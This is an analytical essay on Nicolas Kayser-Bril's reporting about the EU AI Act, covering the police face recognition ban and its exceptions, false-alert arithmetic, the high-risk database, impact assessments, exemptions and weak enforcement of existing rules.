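# Nicolas Kayser-Bril on the EU AI Act and algorithmic accountability

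## Kayser-Bril, AlgorithmWatch and the making of the AI Act

Nicolas Kayser-Bril is a French-German data journalist and head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin and Zurich that investigates automated systems. Between 2020 and 2026 he followed the making of the AI Act, mostly in news analysis, yearly reviews and a newsletter. The Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is an EU law that bans some uses of artificial intelligence and sets duties for others according to risk. He has written a modest amount about it and seldom goes through the law article by article. He focuses on what happens to people when an office or a company lets software judge them, and on whether anyone in authority steps in.

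### From OWNI to AlgorithmWatch

Kayser-Bril taught himself to program and came to AI through data journalism, which involves finding stories in datasets and often writing software to do so. He built the data team at the French news site OWNI, then co-founded the data journalism agency Journalism++, which he managed from 2011 to 2017. He also made interactive applications for Le Monde and was a main author of the *Data Journalism Handbook*, according to AlgorithmWatch's staff page *Dr. Nicolas Kayser-Bril*. In 2015 he won an innovation award for The Migrants' Files, a survey of migrants' deaths at Europe's borders, according to the European Press Prize's *Nicolas Kayser-Bril*. He has worked for AlgorithmWatch since 2019, according to reframe[Tech]'s *Nicolas Kayser-Bril*.

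Kayser-Bril usually writes about "automated systems" where others would write "AI". The term covers any software that makes or prepares decisions about people, whether or not it uses machine learning. *The year automated systems might have been regulated* (Kayser-Bril, 2022) describes a Serbian welfare database that draws on 130 variables, including ethnicity. In less than a year, 22,000 people lost their benefits, typically because the database now picked up small earnings, such as money from selling scrap metal. Nothing in that account depends on machine learning, but the AI Act covers only systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. It leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. Serbia is not in the EU, but a system of fixed rules could do the same harm in a member state and fall outside the Act.

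How far Kayser-Bril's pieces can be relied on as evidence depends on their form. For investigations, he and his colleagues tend to run tests or question the people affected. In 2024 the journalism team generated thousands of pictures with Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion to see where each image generator failed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Annual Report 2024* (2026). For an article on Wolt, a Finnish delivery company, three couriers compared the firm's first "algorithmic transparency report" with their own experience, and the two did not always match. Three couriers are enough to show that a company's account has gaps, but not how many of their colleagues would agree. He has also published a failed attempt to measure newspaper coverage of AI with ChatGPT.

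Kayser-Bril's annual reviews are opinionated and contain some of his clearest statements on the Act, but they cover it briefly. The 2022 review gives it a handful of sentences, alongside the climate, the war in Ukraine and layoffs in Silicon Valley. He also gets some details wrong. He dates the Commission's proposal to "late 2021", when it came out in April of that year. In *The year we waited for action*, Kayser-Bril (2023) names the "European Council" as a negotiator of the final deal, when it was the Council of the EU, a different body. Neither mistake affects his argument, and the reviews are still useful for his judgement of the Act, but readers should rely on the official texts for the law itself.

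The newsletter, Automated Society, goes out every other week to readers who already follow the field. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Newsletters*, a separate monthly "community" newsletter covers the organization's campaigns and events. Automated Society grew from 7,500 to 8,300 subscribers during 2024. Its format suits a quick interpretation of an event, or a single thesis, better than a long discussion of opposing arguments.

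### Whose voice is whose

AlgorithmWatch is a charitable company that dates from 2017 and had 26 employees and interns in June 2026. Its *Transparency & Governance reporting* lists four funders that each supplied more than a tenth of its budget in 2025: the Alfred Landecker Foundation, Stiftung Mercator, the Schöpflin Stiftung and the German federal ministry for education and family affairs. Its *Vision, Mission & Values* commits it to studying automated decisions and explaining them to the public, but also to campaigning and developing rules for their use, so it does not present itself as a neutral newsroom.

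AlgorithmWatch has separate teams for journalism and policy. In 2024 the journalism team consisted of Kayser-Bril and Naiara Bellio, who reported the news, ran the newsletter and gave eight outside journalists coaching and a stipend of €7,200. Several of these fellows worked with the news agency Agence France-Presse on how automation in financial services can close people's bank accounts. Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann's team handled policy. In May 2024 AlgorithmWatch told the digital committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, that Germany must ban remote biometric identification in public spaces, with no exceptions. Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by comparing their face, gait or other bodily traits with a database. That autumn the organisation joined the German branch of the Reclaim Your Face coalition in opposing a government security package.

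The separation is not complete. AlgorithmWatch board member Angela Müller is responsible for both policy and investigations. Kayser-Bril edited the Swiss edition of the *Automating Society Report 2020* (2021) with Fabio Chiusi, Sarah Fischer, Anna Mätzener and Matthias Spielkamp, AlgorithmWatch's executive director. He plainly shares much of the organisation's outlook, but a position paper or coalition letter records what one or more organisations agreed to ask for. Attributing the Bundestag testimony to Kayser-Bril might not be far wrong about his sympathies, but it would credit him with a legal demand that he did not sign.

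Kayser-Bril and AlgorithmWatch responded in different tones to the white paper on AI that the European Commission published in February 2020. Writing as a reporter the day it came out, Kayser-Bril (2020), in *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule*, said that the Commission's programme "fails to seriously appreciate the risks", and his headline ended with the words "forgets regulation". AlgorithmWatch (2020), which hoped to persuade officials, welcomed the Commission's efforts in its formal submission that June and called for rigorous transparency mechanisms that would allow public scrutiny.

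### From white paper to amended law

Three bodies make EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes it. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, each work out their own version and must then agree on one text. Negotiators from all three bodies meet in a "trilogue", an informal negotiation held mostly behind closed doors, and Parliament and the Council then vote on the result. The European Council, a separate body of heads of state or government, sets the EU's general direction and does not normally legislate. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, the American law professors Kaminski and Selbst warn readers not to confuse the European Council with the Council of the EU, a mistake Kayser-Bril made.

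The AI Act began with Ursula von der Leyen, who announced plans in July 2019, shortly before becoming president of the Commission, to regulate AI within 100 days of taking office. By Kayser-Bril's count, she had a white paper, a document that sets out policy options, on day 80. Wahl (2020), in *Commission*, dates the paper to 19 February 2020 and says it aimed to promote the uptake of AI and address its risks. The Commission's legal proposal followed in April 2021.

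The Council settled its position in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Parliament followed in June 2023. At the end of 2022, Kayser-Bril wrote that he expected the Act to become law "in 2023 or 2024". Trilogue negotiators reached a political deal in December 2023. He opened his review of that year by admitting that he had been too optimistic, because the negotiators had agreed on principles but had not yet published the details. Parliament and the Council finished adopting the Act in May 2024, and it entered into force that August.

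Most of the Act's duties were to apply in stages over the years after it entered into force. The EU amended the rules for high-risk systems before they took effect. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which delays and loosens parts of the Act. Parliament and Council reached a provisional agreement in May 2026, and Parliament passed the Omnibus on 16 June. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The amending law has been in force since 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

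### What the Act regulates

The core of the Act is product safety law. Kaminski and Selbst trace its structure to the EU's rules for goods such as toys and lifts. A manufacturer shows that the product meets certain essential requirements, puts a "CE" label on it and may then sell it anywhere in the EU, while national authorities monitor the market for problems. The Act applies this approach to software. It distinguishes "providers", who develop an AI system, from "deployers", who use it, and the duties of each depend on the system's purpose.

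The Act forbids some uses of AI outright, such as scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV footage to build a face recognition database. That ban is one of eight that have applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. A ninth, against AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. The list also includes real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places, with some exceptions. This means matching people against a database as they pass a camera. Retrospective identification, which uses recorded footage, is not on the list.

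High-risk systems, the tier below banned ones, serve purposes the Act lists as sensitive, such as sorting job applicants' CVs, deciding on welfare, scoring borrowers or marking exams. Before putting a CV sorter on the market, its provider must manage its risks, document how it works and make human oversight possible. The employer using it must keep a person in charge and stop using it if it malfunctions. High-risk systems must also be registered in an EU database, part of which is closed to the public, and public bodies must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they use one.

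A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the software's part in the decision and complain to a national authority, according to AlgorithmWatch's *A guide to the AI Act, the EU's new AI rulebook* (2022, last updated in June 2025). Kaminski and Selbst point out that the Act gives individuals no right of redress, so they have to seek it under other laws, such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which national data protection authorities have enforced since May 2018. The high-risk duties for stand-alone systems like the CV sorter will begin in December 2027.

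Transparency duties are lighter. A company that runs a chatbot must tell people they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious, and deepfakes need a label. AlgorithmWatch's unsigned explainer *The AI Act* (2025) adds that police who expose people to emotion recognition do not have to tell them, an exception that matters to the organisation. Most other software, such as a spam filter, carries no duties under the Act.

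General-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, did not fit this scheme. A system's level of risk depends on its purpose, and a model that can draft a love letter or screen a tenant has no single purpose. Kaminski and Selbst describe how lawmakers devised a separate set of rules after ChatGPT came out during the drafting. Tristan Marcelin of the European Parliament's research service writes in *AI Act* (2025) that the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. One duty under the rules for general-purpose models is to publish a summary of the model's training data. These rules have applied since August 2025 but became enforceable only on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported.

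Kayser-Bril argues three main points in his writing on the AI Act: governments should not allow live biometric identification in public, rules without enforcement protect nobody, and industry shaped how the EU came to understand the risks of AI.

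## Whether to ban biometric surveillance in public spaces

In 2019, when face recognition was still new to European policing, Kayser-Bril and a few colleagues asked police forces across the EU whether they used it. That December they counted at least 10 member states where police did, according to Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group with a member on the project. Kayser-Bril's *At least 11 police forces use face recognition in the EU*, updated in June 2020, covered 25 member states. At least 11 had a police force that used face recognition, and eight planned to introduce it. Spain and Belgium did not yet allow it, and two police forces had not yet answered.

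Those figures add up to 23, and Kayser-Bril does not say where the other two countries belong. Lithuania might be one of them, because a spokesperson for its police refused to tell him whether they used the technology. He warns that the review is not comprehensive, because many countries have several police forces with different practices. A single force was enough to put a country among the 11, so the survey gives a minimum number of countries and does not measure how often police used the software.

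The survey also covers uses of face recognition that the AI Act treats very differently. Police mostly used it in criminal investigations. In Lyon, for example, a camera filmed a man stealing a car, his face matched a picture in a database, and he went to prison. Several countries also used live recognition around football stadiums to spot people on lists of violent supporters.

### False alarms

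Kayser-Bril points out in the same article that if 10,000 people who are not wanted walk past software that is right 99% of the time, it will still flag 100 of them. These are false positives, in which the system reports a match between two different people.

How much this matters depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. Suppose there are 10, and the system finds them all. Police then get 110 alerts, of which 9% are correct. With 100 wanted people, half the alerts are correct, and with only one, about 1% are. The software is equally good in each case, but a larger share of its alerts identify the wrong person when fewer wanted people are present.

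Kayser-Bril reports two deployments of face recognition in which most matches were wrong. In a London test in 2018, only 2 of 104 matches were correct. In the Buenos Aires subway, 226 of 1,227 alerts (18%) were correct in one quarter. Some arrests in Buenos Aires also rested on bad records, which better face matching would not have fixed. Police arrested one person on a 2004 court order that someone had forgotten to cancel after the case collapsed, and another because of a typo in an ID number.

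The 1% error rate was an illustration, and current systems can do far better. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and reported a false alert rate of 0.0003%, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. That is about ten false alerts. The table applies both error rates to a crowd of a million people who are not wanted, again assuming that the system finds everyone who is wanted.

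| Wanted people in the crowd | Correct alerts at a 1% false alert rate | Correct alerts at a 0.0003% false alert rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 99.97% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 1% | 97% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 25% |

Even a very accurate system can produce more false alerts than correct ones when few of the people it scans are wanted. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That false alert rate, one in 330,000, is the same as the Met's. We can't tell from the figures whether the cameras missed wanted people or none walked past. The Met's rate doesn't count missed people either, and a force can lower its false alerts by requiring a closer match, but it will then miss more of the people it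 wants.

Accuracy may also differ between groups. Eight out of ten of the Met's false alerts involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The Met says the imbalance is not statistically significant, which may well be true, but there are too few cases to rule out bias. The force also says a test by Britain's National Physical Laboratory found no significant bias, but others dispute that reading, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

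Campaigners have been slow to adjust. AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* (2025) still relied on a test at Berlin's Südkreuz station, where the system wrongly flagged about one person in 200, or 600 a day. That is more than 1,600 times the Met's rate. In *England*, the civil liberties group Statewatch concedes that objections about bias caused by inaccuracy will probably become less and less convincing, but it still opposes most police use of the technology.

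### What better accuracy would not fix

Kayser-Bril's complaint about secrecy remains partly valid. The Lyon car thief's lawyer argued that the match was inadmissible because outsiders did not know how the algorithm worked, but the court disagreed. Finnish and Croatian police told Kayser-Bril that even the name of their supplier was classified. A low average error rate is some reassurance to a defendant, but the defence still cannot check a particular match, and officers can still misuse the software. Kayser-Bril cites American police who had no match for a suspect and ran a photo of a famous lookalike instead.

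Kayser-Bril also argues that police ignore the legal limits on face recognition, an argument that applies however accurate the technology is. In *The year that was not saved by automated systems*, his review of 2021, he wrote that French police used face recognition more than 1,000 times a day, although they are allowed to use it only when absolutely necessary. In November 2023 journalists revealed that the national police and many municipal forces in France had used BriefCam, a video analysis program, with its face recognition switched on. Kayser-Bril called this "absolutely illegal" and added that the interior minister had ordered an investigation while asking for proof that nobody had used the feature.

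Official inspectors found that French gendarmes had used facial recognition unlawfully. Xavier Tracol, a lawyer at the EU's judicial cooperation agency, reports in *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (2025) that gendarmes investigating damage to public buildings during the 2023 riots loaded pictures of two suspects into BriefCam. The software identified both, but the investigation later showed that neither had taken part. The gendarmes had not asked a prosecutor or judge for permission, and they left the search out of the case file. France's data protection authority also found unlawful use in an investigation of the riots, but no live recognition in public. The official findings confirm that police broke the law, but they do not establish the widespread practice that the journalists described.

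A ban on remote biometric identification would not stop the camera software used in Mannheim, because it classifies behaviour and does not compare anyone with a database. The software looks for "abnormal" situations, and AlgorithmWatch revealed in July 2023 that it alerted police when people hugged in the street. Even if it recognised hugs perfectly, it could still send police to look at people who had done nothing wrong. Kayser-Bril had warned about such tools in *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination* (2020), an article on 11 local police forces that used software to interpret images.

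His most ambitious argument is that officials who no longer trust the population, and expect it to lie, turn to surveillance as the only means of control they have left. In *Remote biometric identification is a colonial boomerang*, Kayser-Bril goes back to William Herschel, a British administrator in Bengal in the 1860s. Herschel could not tell Indians apart and did not trust local ways of establishing identity, such as vouching, so he had people put a fingerprint on contracts, deeds and pension claims. Detectives in London and Paris later took the prints and mug shots of suspects, but Herschel, in Kayser-Bril's account, was the first to try biometric identification on a whole population. Aimé Césaire, a poet and politician, argued in 1950 that methods tried out on colonies would return to Europe like a boomerang. Kayser-Bril counts face recognition among these methods.

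The history shows that officials have used biometrics to make up for a lack of trust, but it is much weaker support for the claim that European police buy face recognition today for the same reason. Kayser-Bril reaches that conclusion mainly by ruling out other motives, such as safety, crowd control and a taste for gadgets. He offers no evidence that officials in the countries that adopt the technology trust people less than officials elsewhere do. The parallel with Herschel is also imperfect, because someone who pressed a finger onto a deed knew about it and took part, whereas people identified remotely may never find out.

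Kayser-Bril dismisses crowd control, citing Indonesia, where live recognition did not stop a youth revolt in 2025 from forcing concessions. AlgorithmWatch's explainer *Show Your Face and AI Tells Who You Are* describes a different outcome in Argentina. Two days before a big demonstration, the government threatened to identify people by their faces and cut their benefits, and few turned up. Neither case proves much alone, but Argentina suggests that surveillance can keep people at home even if it cannot stop a crowd that has already formed. Kayser-Bril himself writes that demonstrators lose the protection of the crowd once police can identify everyone in it. That danger grows as the software improves.

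### Cameras and crime

In the same essay, Kayser-Bril claims that numerous studies of remote surveillance found no effect on crime or safety "except in car parks". Reviewers had found roughly this by 2009. In *Public Area CCTV and Crime Prevention*, Welsh and Farrington (2009) compared areas that had installed cameras with areas that had not. Crime fell by 16% overall, largely because of a 51% fall in car parks. The Campbell Collaboration's *Closed circuit television (CCTV) as a crime prevention tool* (2024) summarises 44 evaluations, 34 of them British, and reports a modest effect on property crime and none on violent crime.

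Welsh, Farrington and colleagues later extended their review to 80 evaluations, and car parks were no longer the only exception. According to the Victorian Government in Australia, they found that cameras may also reduce crime in residential areas and work best when someone actively monitors them. But they advised against cameras in town centres unless the cameras were part of a wider set of measures or the area had a serious crime problem. Kayser-Bril therefore overstates his case in general, but he is close to right about the streets and squares where people argue about face recognition.

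It is less clear that these findings apply to live face recognition, which the CCTV reviews did not test. An ordinary camera may deter a thief or help whoever is watching the screen, while live face recognition picks out people already on a police list.

The direct evidence is limited and mixed. Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits* reports that university researchers found no clear evidence of benefits when they compared police trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice. A statistical comparison of American cities between 1997 and 2020 linked police use of face recognition to lower rates of homicide and felony violence. It covered police face recognition in general, so it cannot show the effect of live cameras in a public square.

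The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in Croydon, south London, fell by 10.5% during the six-month pilot compared with the same period a year earlier. A before-and-after comparison of one area cannot show how much of the fall was due to the cameras. The Met also reported a 21% fall in offences of violence against women and girls but, as Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) noted, gave no evidence directly linking it to face recognition.

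### The case for limited use

Police can make a better case for live facial recognition by citing arrests than by citing the crime rate. The technology led to 962 arrests in London in the year to September 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Over a quarter of them concerned violence against women and girls, including rape and strangulation. Arresting a wanted rapist or finding a kidnapped child has value even if the borough's crime figures do not change, so Kayser-Bril's point about crime statistics does not answer this argument.

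Governments add that judges and narrow rules can keep the technology in check. After gang shootings killed 23 bystanders in three years, Sweden's parliament passed a law on police use of live facial recognition, due to take effect on 1 July 2026. Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* explains that police need a court's permission and must show that the use is "absolutely necessary". Italy's interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, promised that his government's plan involved no "generalised Big Brother", Il Sole 24 Ore reported. British judges have accepted some of this reasoning. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found live recognition in South Wales proportionate but said that police had too much discretion over where to use it and whom to look for. In 2026 London's Metropolitan Police defeated a court challenge to its use of the technology, according to its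 *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*.

The Met's figures don't show how many of those 962 people it would have caught anyway. They do show that it scanned over 3,000 faces for each arrest, and in Essex the ratio was nearly 19,000 to one. London's results are also a poor guide to what the AI Act would allow. Some of the people arrested in Croydon had breached court-imposed conditions, which is hard to fit into the Act's list of crimes, such as murder, terrorism and human trafficking. An EU force that kept to the Act would search for fewer people and should expect fewer arrests.

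### Article 5 since February 2025

The European Parliament wanted a complete ban on biometric identification in public, and several member states wanted more room for their police, according to Magenta (2026), in *EU warns Italy over facial recognition*. Article 5 of the Act is the compromise. Despite its general ban, police may use live identification in public:

- to search for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
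- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find someone suspected of a crime on the Act's list that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

None of these exceptions applies automatically, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the required steps. A member state must first pass a law that permits the use. The police must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in the EU database. A court or independent authority must approve each use beforehand, except in a real emergency, when police must apply for approval within 24 hours. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The ban does not cover a shop that scans its customers for its own purposes, though other rules do.

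When negotiators agreed on the exceptions in December 2023, Kayser-Bril predicted that they would in practice mean "everywhere, all the time". He mentioned terrorist threats and missing people. The final text, which came out later, also covers suspects, so its exceptions are broader than he described, though its safeguards are stricter than his phrase implies.

Three years later the forecast has not come true in the EU, but governments have tested the limits of the ban. Hungary passed surveillance laws in March 2025, a month after the ban took effect. The laws breach the ban, according to a legal analysis in *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary* from EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. The government planned to use face recognition to identify and prosecute people who attended Budapest Pride. AlgorithmWatch credits protests from across Europe with preventing this.

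Italy came closer to Kayser-Bril's prediction. Italian police had a face recognition system at Rome's Olimpico stadium before they had a legal basis for it. In March 2025 Interior Minister Piantedosi assured senators that the stadium's cameras respected privacy law. Little more than two months passed before the ministry suspended them, after Italy's privacy regulator objected, according to IrpiMedia, an Italian investigative outlet.

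The government then drafted a decree to supply the legal basis. One article largely repeated the Act's exceptions. Another let police collect the biometric data of everyone passing through squares, stadiums and other sensitive places, and keep it for seven days in case someone committed a crime. In July 2026 a Commission spokesperson responded that the Act does not allow AI to monitor people's daily movements in public.

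The version of the decree that Italian ministers approved on 4 August provides for checks by a prosecutor and a judge, rules out permanent biometric archives and requires images to be deleted after seven days, according to il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026). Permission for live recognition covers a defined area for up to 15 days and can be extended once for the same length. If police act without permission, they must delete the data unless they obtained it lawfully "on another legal basis". Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* points out that the decree does not specify what that basis could be. Italy had switched on live recognition by 1 October, as McConvey (2026) reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk*.

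England and Wales, where the AI Act does not apply and no specific law governs the technology, come closest to "everywhere, all the time". In January 2026 the government said it would pay for 40 more camera vans, bringing the total to 50, enough for every police force to have one, according to Statewatch. In May the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time. Sweden and Italy have stayed well short of that, which suggests that Article 5 does restrain police. But Kayser-Bril correctly expected governments to treat the exceptions as an invitation to legislate.

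### Recorded footage and the demand for a full ban

Retrospective identification, which Article 5 does not ban, is far more common than real-time identification. Tracol lists 16 member states whose police already use it in investigations. Austrian police had used their software 581 times and identified 83 suspects. This helps investigations and doesn't require police to stop anyone in the street. But police can also use recorded footage to reconstruct where someone went and whom they met over months or years, and to identify people who went to a demonstration long before anyone took an interest in them.

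The line between live and retrospective use is unclear because retrospective matching takes place after a "significant delay", and the Act does not specify how long that is. The Commission's guidelines specify only that police cannot avoid the ban by adding a minor delay. Under Italy's draft, for example, the cameras would have collected everyone's data immediately, but the government could still say that identification came later, after a crime.

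Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’* reports that Svenja Hahn, a German liberal member of the European Parliament, complained that the final Act let police use retrospective recognition without a court's approval, which was not part of the December 2023 deal. Police who use retrospective recognition will have to follow some procedural rules. In *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, EDRi expected these rules around mid-2026, but the AI Omnibus has since delayed the duties for such high-risk systems until December 2027.

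While Parliament was working on its position, AlgorithmWatch signed an open letter with the Reclaim Your Face campaign and 51 other groups. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Members of the European Parliament could protect us from biometric surveillance*, they asked for a ban on all remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, live or retrospective, by companies as well as public bodies, with no exceptions. This was the coalition's demand. Kayser-Bril himself asks for a registry of automated systems in his survey and makes no legal demand in his 2025 essay.

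The campaign's reasoning applies whatever the error rate, because a system has to scan everybody to find one person in a crowd. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023) therefore counts any such search as mass surveillance, however good the reason for it. A police officer with a photograph also looks at everyone who walks past, but cannot check three million faces a year or go back to last spring's footage and find a face in it.

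Whether that justifies a ban without exceptions depends on what one thinks the harm is. If being scanned is itself the harm, a judge's approval does not remove it, and the coalition is right. If the harm comes from what police do with a match, good safeguards could be enough, and a total ban would mean giving up some searches for kidnapped children. But safeguards work only if police follow them, and the gendarmes who used BriefCam did not ask for the permission French law required. The Act already lets member states that agree with the coalition ban both live and retrospective identification in their own law.

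## Public registers, impact assessments and enforcement

Kayser-Bril found that some police forces would not name their face recognition supplier, and concluded that "a registry of all automated decision-making processes is sorely needed". The reasoning is that people cannot challenge a system if they do not know it exists. He did not say who should run the registry or what an entry should contain.

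### The welfare cases

In his review of 2022, Kayser-Bril applied the same worry to welfare offices. He reported that France's national welfare system scores every recipient every month to assess their "risk". Many social workers privately disagreed with this and quit, and he thought their departures would make privatisation easier. He added that a welfare database in Serbia had caused 22,000 people to lose their benefits, and that Roma people were hit hardest.

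The Serbian figure of 22,000 counts everyone who lost support, whether or not the office was right to stop it. Since small earnings were the typical reason, many of these people may have lost support because officials could now apply a harsh rule to everybody, rather than because of a faulty calculation. Kayser-Bril gives no number of people wrongly investigated or cut off in France.

A public register would have helped these people only partly. A Serbian scrap seller might have learned from an entry what data the office was collecting, but the rule on earnings would still have applied.

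### What the Act makes public

The AI Act's database is narrower than the registry Kayser-Bril asked for, because it covers only AI systems, and only those built for purposes on the high-risk list. Providers must register a high-risk system before they sell it, and public bodies must register their use of it before they start using it, according to the European Commission's *Article 49*. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

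A provider's entry gives the system's name, purpose, the countries where it is available and a basic description of its data and logic, according to the European Commission's *Annex VIII*. A public body adds its own name and summaries of its fundamental rights impact assessment and any data protection assessment. Lawmakers wanted the public to be able to search these entries by keyword, according to a recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

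Only some organisations that use high-risk systems have to assess the effects on people's rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* places this duty on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score borrowers or price life and health insurance. The table shows how the two duties combine for an organisation that buys its software from a supplier.

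| Who uses the system | Must assess effects on rights | Must register its use | What the public database shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare office scoring claimants | Yes | Yes | Supplier's entry, the office's name and summaries of its assessments |
| Police force searching recorded footage for faces | Yes | Yes, in the closed part | Nothing |
| Private bank scoring borrowers | Yes | No | Supplier's entry |
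| Private employer sorting CVs | No | No | Supplier's entry |

Someone turned down for a job could find out from the database that a CV sorter is on sale in Spain, but only the employer could tell them whether it had used the sorter.

Kayser-Bril does not mention impact assessments in his survey or in his reviews of 2021, 2022 and 2023. AlgorithmWatch and eight other organisations welcome them in a joint paper, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), and argue that the assessments should cover all fundamental rights, including people's ability to challenge a decision. The organisations point out that a data protection assessment usually concentrates on data security, while some harm comes from automation itself or from data that is not personal.

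*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum and leaves public authorities free to examine a system more rigorously before they use it. It contrasts this with the duties on providers, which the EU has fully harmonised so that AI products can circulate freely. On that reading, a city can publish a full assessment of its welfare software without waiting for the EU to require it.

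### The exemptions

The Commission's original draft treated every AI system meant for a listed purpose as high-risk. Parliament and the Council added an exception. Under Article 6 of the final Act, a provider can conclude that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The argument for the exception is that requirements should be proportionate, so software that spots duplicate benefit applications should not need the same paperwork as software that assesses them.

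AlgorithmWatch and 118 other organisations asked lawmakers to drop the change. They objected in *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (Aszódi, 2023) that a company could decide for itself whether the law applied to it. The final Act partly addresses this objection. A provider that exempts itself must document its reasoning, show it to the authorities on request and still register the system. A system that profiles people also counts as high-risk whatever its provider thinks, so a provider would struggle to exempt a monthly risk score for welfare recipients.

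Police, migration and border authorities register their high-risk systems in a closed part of the database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. Even there, the entries leave out the description of the system's data and logic and the summary of the impact assessment. The recital that provides for the closed part gives no reason for the secrecy. The obvious argument is that a public entry could show suspects what to avoid. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the details of an investigation, but less reasonable for withholding the fact that a force owns face recognition software. Some police forces named their supplier when Kayser-Bril asked. A journalist who wanted to repeat his survey would still have to write to every force, even after the database is finished.

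The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. Lawmakers justified this exemption by pointing to the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. The Act does apply if police use the same software against ordinary crime, but outsiders will find it hard to check how a government classifies a system that it does not have to register.

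The fourth exemption covers systems already in use. Under Article 111, a high-risk system that is on the market before the new rules start has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The EU's stated reason is that providers need time. The EU's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also specifies that the exemption applies to the model rather than the individual copy, so a company that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can go on selling identical ones.

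A hiring system sold before 2 December 2027 could therefore stay outside the Act indefinitely. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the law, made this point to Soares (2026) in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, said companies had an incentive to rush the riskiest systems to market, because those carry the most obligations. How far companies can exploit this depends on what counts as a significant change. A supplier would soon lose customers if it never improved its CV sorter after 2027, but it could try to pass off each update as minor.

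Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. If the Act's definition of AI covers France's welfare scoring, the agency could have until then to assess and register it, ten years after Kayser-Bril called for a registry.

### Rights without enforcement

Kayser-Bril has written more about enforcement than about any exemption. He expected the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to bring a new standard of transparency. But he thought the GDPR's record "doesn't offer much hope" that authorities would enforce them.

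His main example is Clearview AI, an American company that scrapes pictures from the internet and sells face recognition to police. In 2022 the French, Greek and Italian data protection authorities each fined it €20 million, the maximum, for collecting the pictures without consent. Clearview ignored the orders and had paid none of the fines by December, when Kayser-Bril was writing.

Kayser-Bril then tested the GDPR with his own case. Late in 2022 he asked PimEyes, a face recognition search engine, to delete its pictures of him. When it did not, he complained to Berlin's data protection authority on 10 January 2023. The authority acknowledged the complaint two weeks later and promised to keep him informed. By the end of the year, he had heard nothing more and could still find his face on the site.

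In other cases, authorities saw nothing to enforce. In August 2021 AlgorithmWatch revealed that LinkedIn's recruiting tool automatically rejected candidates from other countries, which is illegal in the EU when the candidates are EU nationals. LinkedIn promised changes, but Kayser-Bril reports that neither European nor national authorities saw a problem. The same thing happened when AlgorithmWatch showed that Google Maps and TomTom sent drivers illegally down streets reserved for bicycles. The companies promised to act but did not.

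The three couriers who found gaps in Wolt's transparency report could compare it with their own working days, but they could not inspect the software. An entry in the EU database will have the same weakness if no authority checks it, because providers describe their own systems.

Kayser-Bril also reports cases in which the law worked. After journalists revealed that French police used a tool for automated video surveillance, several organisations sued, and one court ordered the town of Deauville to stop using it. Rotterdam suspended a discriminatory welfare algorithm. He credits the suspension to Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch investigative outlet that had obtained details of the algorithm through freedom of information requests, but his review covers it too briefly for readers to tell how much the reporting contributed. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the credit score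 of Schufa, Germany's largest credit bureau, amounted to profiling. A decision based solely on such a score is therefore forbidden unless national law makes an exception.

The Schufa ruling has a wider effect than the other two. Deauville and Rotterdam each had to stop using one system, but courts across the EU must follow the Court of Justice. The AI Act also uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, so a company that scores people will find it harder to argue that its system is not high-risk. Kayser-Bril was still cautious and expected credit scores to remain opaque for some time.

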